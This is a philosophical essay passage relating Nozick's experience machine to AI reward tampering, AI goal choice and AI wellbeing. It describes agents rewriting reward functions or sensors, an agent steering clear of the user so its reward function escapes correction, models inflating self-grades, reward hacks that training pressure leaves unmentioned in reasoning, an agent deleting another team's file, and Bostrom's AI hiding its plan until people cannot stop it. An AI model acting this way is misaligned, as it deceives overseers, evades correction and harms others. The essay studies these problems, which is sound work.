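Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of tampering. An agent can tamper with its reward function, the rule that turns information about the world into a reward, or with the information that rule uses. They count the rats' electrodes as the first kind and virtual-reality headsets as the second.

To prevent the first kind, they change what the agent adds up when it plans, an idea they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. A standard agent adds up the rewards that future states will receive from whatever reward function it has at the time. The revised agent adds up the rewards that its current reward function would give those states, so it gains nothing by later installing one that gives higher rewards.

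This doesn't protect the sensor. Suppose the parcel agent has a third option, to rewrite its reward function to always return 1,000, leaving the parcels where they are and the sensor at 0.

| What the agent maximises | Do the job | Alter the sensor | Rewrite the reward function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future reward | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Predicted readings, scored by the present reward function | 10 | 100 | 0 |
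| Predicted outcomes, scored by the present reward function | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Schmidhuber's change moves the agent from the first row to the second, where the agent leaves the reward function alone but still alters the sensor. To reach the third row, Everitt and colleagues use Bill Hibbard's proposal to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. In their example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to have arrived without going anywhere. If the car's model of the world still places it in the garage, faking the signal earns it no reward.

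But the agent still learns about the world through its sensors. If its observations never show how the task is going, its beliefs won't either. Like Nozick's deceived husband, it can care about the real outcome and be wrong about whether it has achieved it. The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and those beliefs must be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard acknowledges the need for accuracy but says that an agent with a bad model will fail seriously in much simpler ways than wireheading, just as a person who mistook a pistol for a hair dryer might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

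The remedy also assumes that the present goal is the right one. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designers want diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, and it will receive a correction if it passes the user. It can also change the reward settings itself. A standard agent sets them to reward both and collects everything. An agent that judges by its present reward function, and anticipates that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if its present reward function would govern all its later actions. This agent has no incentive to avoid the correction, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds, as intended. None of these designs helps if the user's correction is also wrong,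 and Everitt and colleagues leave open how to specify a good reward function.

### How far the comparison with Nozick goes

When Yampolskiy discusses human wireheading, he calls the experience machine one of the best efforts to refute hedonism. He then collects arguments that a sufficiently advanced machine would refuse to wirehead. In the best known, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want people to die, so if he knows what the pill does, he will refuse it, even though he would be glad to kill once he had taken it.

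Refusing Nozick's machine can look very similar. Someone who wants to write a novel can predict that in the tank she would feel as if she had written one, but that no novel would exist. She judges that future by her present values, as the agent in the third row of the table does.

Yampolskiy doubts that this would keep a machine safe. He argues that even if an agent were 99% accurate about the effects of changing its reward function, one decision in a hundred would be wrong, and a machine making trillions of decisions a second would go astray as soon as someone turned it on. That overstates the danger, because few of those decisions need to involve self-modification, and a cautious agent could leave its reward function alone when in doubt. He also suggests that an agent might realise that its real aim is to fulfil goals in general, and switch to easier ones. Such an agent would be like the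 desire-satisfaction theorist to whom Lowe and Stenberg offer a pill that makes the taker want only the machine. But an agent whose goal is to get parcels delivered doesn't have that general aim, and wouldn't acquire it by understanding its own design.

The comparison fails when we treat the choice as evidence about wellbeing. A reward signal is a number, and it can go up without anyone feeling anything. Yampolskiy says that he knows of no way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain in the human sense. Whether an agent uses the delusion box is therefore no evidence about whether pleasure or contact with reality is what matters. Philosophers infer what is good for people from the best explanation of why they refuse the experience machine. We already know why an artificial agent chooses as it does, because its designers chose its goal. Ring and Orseau could reverse an agent's choice by giving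 it a different goal.

### Language models and their grades

Seizing the reward signal is different from gaming a test. A student who copies a classmate's answers is gaming the exam, but still has to hand in something the examiner will accept. A student who breaks into the school's computer and changes the grade has seized the signal, because the grade no longer depends on the exam. Most recent evidence about language models is of gaming.

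In the case closest to wireheading, models graded their own work. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models on three tasks. When a model's own grades determined its reward, the grades rose substantially without matching gains in accuracy, particularly on ambiguous tasks such as summarising. Separating the grades from the reward reduced the inflation, although the models could remain overconfident. Because the experiment gave the models control of their reward, it shows that models can learn through training to exploit such control, but not that they will seek it.

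*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon model on what happens when training acts on a model's written reasoning as well as its answers. The results come from one small training run that was not part of any production model. Signs of reward hacking, which means scoring well without really doing the task, rose by 26% in the model's solutions, while wording related to hacking fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, so the pressure on the reasoning probably reduced them. These figures cover shortcuts in general and are not evidence that the model tampered with its grader.

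Published rates of reward hacking often combine the two behaviours. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan reported rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its definition includes tampering with the scorer, but also reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing boundaries (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one of the test's examples, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. Judging outcomes by the present goal would not have prevented this, because the agent had freed up the space and its goal left out the other team.

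## What a powerful AI should be asked to promote

An AI that leaves its reward signal alone can still do harm if its goal is wrong. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it can do this only in roughly the way its designers intended, by giving helpful answers, being pleasant and making money. Once it is capable enough, it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and reliably. It may hide this idea for as long as people could stop it.

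### A bad measure or a bad goal

One possible fault is a bad measure of happiness. Like Olds's rats, the sponsor might crave the current without enjoying it, in which case the AI has maximised something other than happiness. Bostrom explains that this mistake is easy to make because programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so the programmer has to define it, ultimately using mathematical operators and memory addresses. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, gives the simpler example of an AI that is supposed to make people smile and does so by acting on their facial muscles. The AI may fully understand what its programmers meant, but its goal is still to produce smiles.

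Now suppose the measure is perfect, and the sponsor really is blissful for the rest of a long life. Bostrom calls him "a grinning idiot", and most readers probably agree. If this life is bad for him, happiness can't be the only thing that is good for him. That is Nozick's point, but a hedonist can consistently reject it and accept the electrodes. A better definition of happiness would fix the first AI whichever theory of wellbeing is true, but if happiness is the wrong goal, a better definition would only make the AI better at pursuing it.

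### The case against a goal of pleasure

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) ask readers to imagine a very powerful genie that will return in fifty years, demand a consistent set of moral principles and enforce them literally, throughout the universe, forever. If given hedonistic utilitarianism, the principle of maximising total pleasure, the genie would fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience there is. Muehlhauser and Helm expect a sufficiently capable AI to resemble the genie, because it would have great power and would follow its instructions without common sense.

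They also consider an AI that maximises human pleasure as neuroscientists describe it. On the account they cite, pleasure is a gloss that certain brain regions add to a sensation. The AI could add as much gloss as possible to everything people sense, which they compare to plugging us all into Nozick's machines. Or it could rebuild our brains so that lying still on the ground gave us the most pleasure possible. They infer from our dislike of such worlds that pleasure is not the only thing we value.

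Only some of their examples test hedonism as a theory of wellbeing. If an AI filled the universe with tiny minds, nobody now alive would benefit, so someone who thinks only pleasure is good for a person could object as strongly as anyone else. The universal experience machine is a better test because existing people would get the pleasure.

Yudkowsky reached a similar view by considering a smaller case. The futurist Greg Stock predicted pills that would simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real discovery couldn't match it. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would make sure never to take them. He thinks a discovery has value only if it is real and somebody enjoys it. He applies this to the future as a whole, and cares whether people get what they have through their own efforts or because something more powerful arranged it.

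These arguments are about what people value, which can differ from what is good for them, as Silverstein's example of addicted smokers showed. That difference matters less here than it did for Nozick. If designers want an AI to bring about a future that people want, the fact that people don't want this one is enough reason to reject it.

### The hedonist's reply

A hedonist can reply that people are sometimes wrong about what to want. Yudkowsky may value real discovery too much to ever take the pill, and still be better off if he did. The surveys give the hedonist some support, since people's answers depend on whether they start inside or outside the machine and whether their friends are with them. And our horror at a planet of people lying on the ground is a reaction to how it looks from outside, though nobody would be outside to see it.

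She can add that refusing does harm, possibly to people other than those who refuse. The philosopher Stephen Law would not enter the machine himself, but in *The Experience Machine Beckons. How Should We Respond?* (2026), an essay for the John Templeton Foundation, he accepts that a virtual life may be preferable for someone whose real life would be miserable. A designer with good friends and interesting work who rules out bliss as a goal also rules it out for people in chronic pain. If hedonism is true, the designer has left them with worse lives for the sake of something that does them no good, and a powerful AI could extend that loss to billions of people in every later generation.

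This seems to me a serious argument for offering people the machine, but a weaker one for imposing it. An AI that could build the machine could presumably also treat pain and depression while leaving its patients in the world with their families.

### Four goals compared

The table covers the case where an AI pursues a single goal as well as it can, with no separate rule about consent, and the machine works as Nozick described.

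| Goal | Would the AI plug in everyone unasked? | Would it plug in those who ask? | How the goal can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Felt pleasure | Yes, if nothing else gives people more pleasure | Yes, on the same condition | The AI maximises a brain signal that isn't pleasure, or measures pleasure correctly and sacrifices everything else |
| Reported satisfaction | Yes, if people would give higher ratings inside | Yes, on the same condition | The AI raises the ratings through flattery, pressure or control over what people report |
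| Fulfilled preferences | No, if it counts present preferences, since most people would refuse | Yes, unless the machine would frustrate stronger desires | The AI gives people new preferences that are easier to fulfil |
| A list of goods | No, if contact with reality has enough weight | Usually not, unless choosing for oneself also has great weight | The AI imposes the list-writer's mistakes on everybody |

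An AI asked to promote a list of goods, such as friendship and achievement, would protect most people from the machine, but it could also shut out someone who understands the choice and still wants to enter. It might also press those goods on people who would rather be left alone.

Asking an AI to satisfy people's preferences is less safe than it looks. Muehlhauser and Helm think an AI that maximised fulfilled desires would probably rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground. Each person's desires are partly inconsistent and conflict with other people's, so even a planet-wide utopia would leave many unfulfilled. Changing the desires avoids both problems. Designers could block this by having the AI judge every future by the preferences people have now, much as some agents judge the future by their present reward function. But the outcome would then depend heavily on which moment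 counts as "now".

### Whose preferences, and when

Status quo bias makes this matter in practice. In Weijers's survey, 84% of students refused to enter the machine. In De Brigard's, 54% of the group given no details of life outside chose to leave it. If the two groups were comparable, then out of every 100 people, 54 would want reality wherever they started, 16 would want the machine wherever they started, and 30 would want whichever life they already had. These numbers are only an illustration, because the surveys are too small and too different to support a real estimate.

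An AI that fulfils preferences would leave those 30 people wherever it found them. If they had lived in machines since birth, the AI would keep them there and could correctly report that they wanted to stay. Whoever chooses where people start therefore partly determines what they will prefer. An AI cannot use people's preferences to decide which preferences to consult.

One proposal is that an AI should promote what people would prefer under better conditions. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend this, partly because people know their own desires poorly. In one experiment they describe, researchers showed men photographs of two women and asked which was more attractive. The researchers sometimes swapped the photographs by sleight of hand before asking the men to explain their choice. Very few men noticed, and the others explained why they liked the face they had just rejected. If people can invent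 reasons this easily, the reasons they give for refusing the experience machine may be unreliable too.

The best-known version is Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*. An AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and would act on the wishes that converge. This leaves room for moral progress and may remove some contradictions. For example, a woman who wants cake but wishes she didn't might lose that desire. Muehlhauser and Helm list problems they can't yet solve, including whose values to extrapolate, how to extrapolate them, how far they would converge, and whether a machine would keep them as it improved itself.

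The experience machine is a hard case for this proposal. A fully informed person would know what both lives are like, but the machine's users believe that it is real, and nobody can share that experience while knowing that it isn't. Removing status quo bias might not produce agreement either, since Weijers's students split almost evenly over Boris, whose past gave him no single status quo. If idealised preferences were similarly divided, an AI would have no common wish to act on, and the obvious course would be to let each person choose.

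### From "good for a person" to what an AI should do

Even if we proved a theory of wellbeing, we couldn't work out from it alone what an AI should do. Hedonism, for example, implies at most that people would be better off in the experience machine. To conclude that an AI should put them there, we also need premises about consent, fairness between people, and how to act when we might be wrong.

Doctors generally may not treat a competent adult who refuses, even when the treatment would help her, and she doesn't first have to prove that she is unbiased. If the same holds for an AI, it generally may not put a competent adult in the machine against her will, whatever explains her refusal. The debate over status quo bias then matters much less for what the AI may do than for what is good for people. But consent can't settle everything, since infants and future generations can't give it.

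Fairness matters even if everyone who enters the machine has asked to. Nozick stipulated that nobody needs you to stay outside, but a real person who enters leaves friends behind, and each departure makes the outside world a little emptier for those who prefer it. Another question is whether an AI may make existing people worse off to create a larger number of happy minds, as the genie would. *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, by Brett Frischmann and Evan Selinger, adds a concern about later generations, treating humanity as a shared resource made up of ideals and commitments passed from one generation to the next.

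Uncertainty about values doesn't automatically favour caution. Suppose a real life contains 5 points of pleasure and a machine life contains 9. Suppose also that hedonism has a 50% chance of being true, and that if it is false, contact with reality adds *R* points to the real life. The real life is then worth 5 + 0.5*R* on average, so it is better than the machine life only if *R* exceeds 8, which is more than all the pleasure the real life contains.

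Caution is favoured because people can enter the machine later but may not be able to get out. If hedonism is true, everybody loses a year's extra pleasure by waiting a year, but if it is false, those who enter for good lose everything reality would have added from then on. Hedonists will point out that some people will die in misery during the wait. That is a good reason to let those people in when they ask, but not to plug in anyone else.

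### What developers ask of their models

Developers already have to decide whether a model should please people or serve them in some other way. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the revision's five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

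*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the parts of the spec closest to the problem of idealised preferences. OpenAI criticises both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what somebody really wants. It asks the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information or more time to think, and to raise this with her when appropriate. For example, it might suggest that she could regret sending an angry email. The model should not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made. Idealised preferences can therefore give the model a reason to speak up, but not the authority to act for her.

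Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. One difficult case might be a woman who, after careful thought, wants to spend every evening in a simulated romance. On his reading, the model should warn people who are making a mistake and then let them make it, which suggests that it would help her.

He also regrets that OpenAI cut back its guidance on kindness and loving humanity, and he contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. This difference could matter for flattery, because a model that reliably cared about its users, if training can produce one, might avoid forms of flattery that the writer of a rule had not foreseen. Both documents describe what the companies intend, which is only weak evidence of how their models behave.

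### Companions and small experience machines

Law argues that modest experience machines already exist and that many are useful. Chess computers give people the experience of playing a human opponent, and simulated patients let doctors practise diagnosis. He is fairly sympathetic to robotic carers for lonely old people and "griefbots", which imitate the dead. In these cases the users can know what they are dealing with.

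Law worries more about artificial friends, therapists and lovers. Companies can design them to be more affirming and less demanding than any human friend, and keep refining them until they are very hard to give up. A system that learns from users' ratings would similarly be rewarded for flattering them, which is the problem with making reported satisfaction its goal. Law thinks a friendship with such a companion would be a waste of time for someone who believed it was human, even if she never found out the truth.

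That last judgement is Nozick's, and a hedonist will reject it. It also doesn't apply to a user who knows that her companion is a program, since she isn't deceived, though she may still lack a friend who cares about her. Law's other objection is harder for a hedonist to dismiss. Nozick's machine came from friendly suppliers who wanted nothing in return, but a company could wait until a subscriber depends on her artificial boyfriend and then raise the price astronomically. It could also shape the political and religious attitudes of children who grow up talking to its products. Law offers these as warnings and doesn't measure how often they happen. The point about children is especially awkward for anyone who wants AI to serve people's preferences, because the company would be serving preferences it had helped to form.

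### What would be good for an AI

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask whether an AI could itself have a life that goes well or badly. They focus on *language agents*, which combine a language model with files that record the agent's observations, goals and plans in ordinary sentences. One such agent, in a simulated town called Smallville, had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident and asked them what they would like to do at the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that an agent like this has beliefs and desires, according to most theories of what those are.

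They use the experience machine first in the familiar way, as an argument against hedonism. This matters for AI because, if hedonism is true and pleasure is a particular kind of feeling, language agents probably have no wellbeing. They then use it against the claim that only conscious beings can have wellbeing. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person's life can go very badly although her experiences are very good, so some of what is good for her lies outside her experience.
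2. Something that isn't conscious could possess some of these goods, such as fulfilled desires, knowledge and achievement.
3. Anything that can possess such a good has wellbeing.
4. So something that isn't conscious could have wellbeing.

Everyone in Nozick's examples is conscious, so knowledge might still be good only for beings who can feel, even if it isn't itself a feeling. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply by imagining a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences. If we gave it one constant experience, of a blank white field, it would seem odd for its achievements to suddenly become good for it. This is a good objection to requiring just any experience, but a defender of the requirement can still say that the experience must be connected with the goods. For example, an achievement might benefit only someone who can care about it in a way she feels. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini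 call a similar proposal by Lin ad hoc, but it is no more ad hoc than their own third premise, which many people would doubt once they saw where it led.

They don't claim to have proved that any AI has wellbeing. They think we may never know, and they recommend extreme caution because it would be wrong to harm an AI without a benefit that outweighs the harm. If they are right about desires, it would be good for the agent in Smallville if the party actually took place. A programmer who cancelled the party and wrote a happy memory of it into the agent's files would be doing to the agent what Nozick's machine would do to us.
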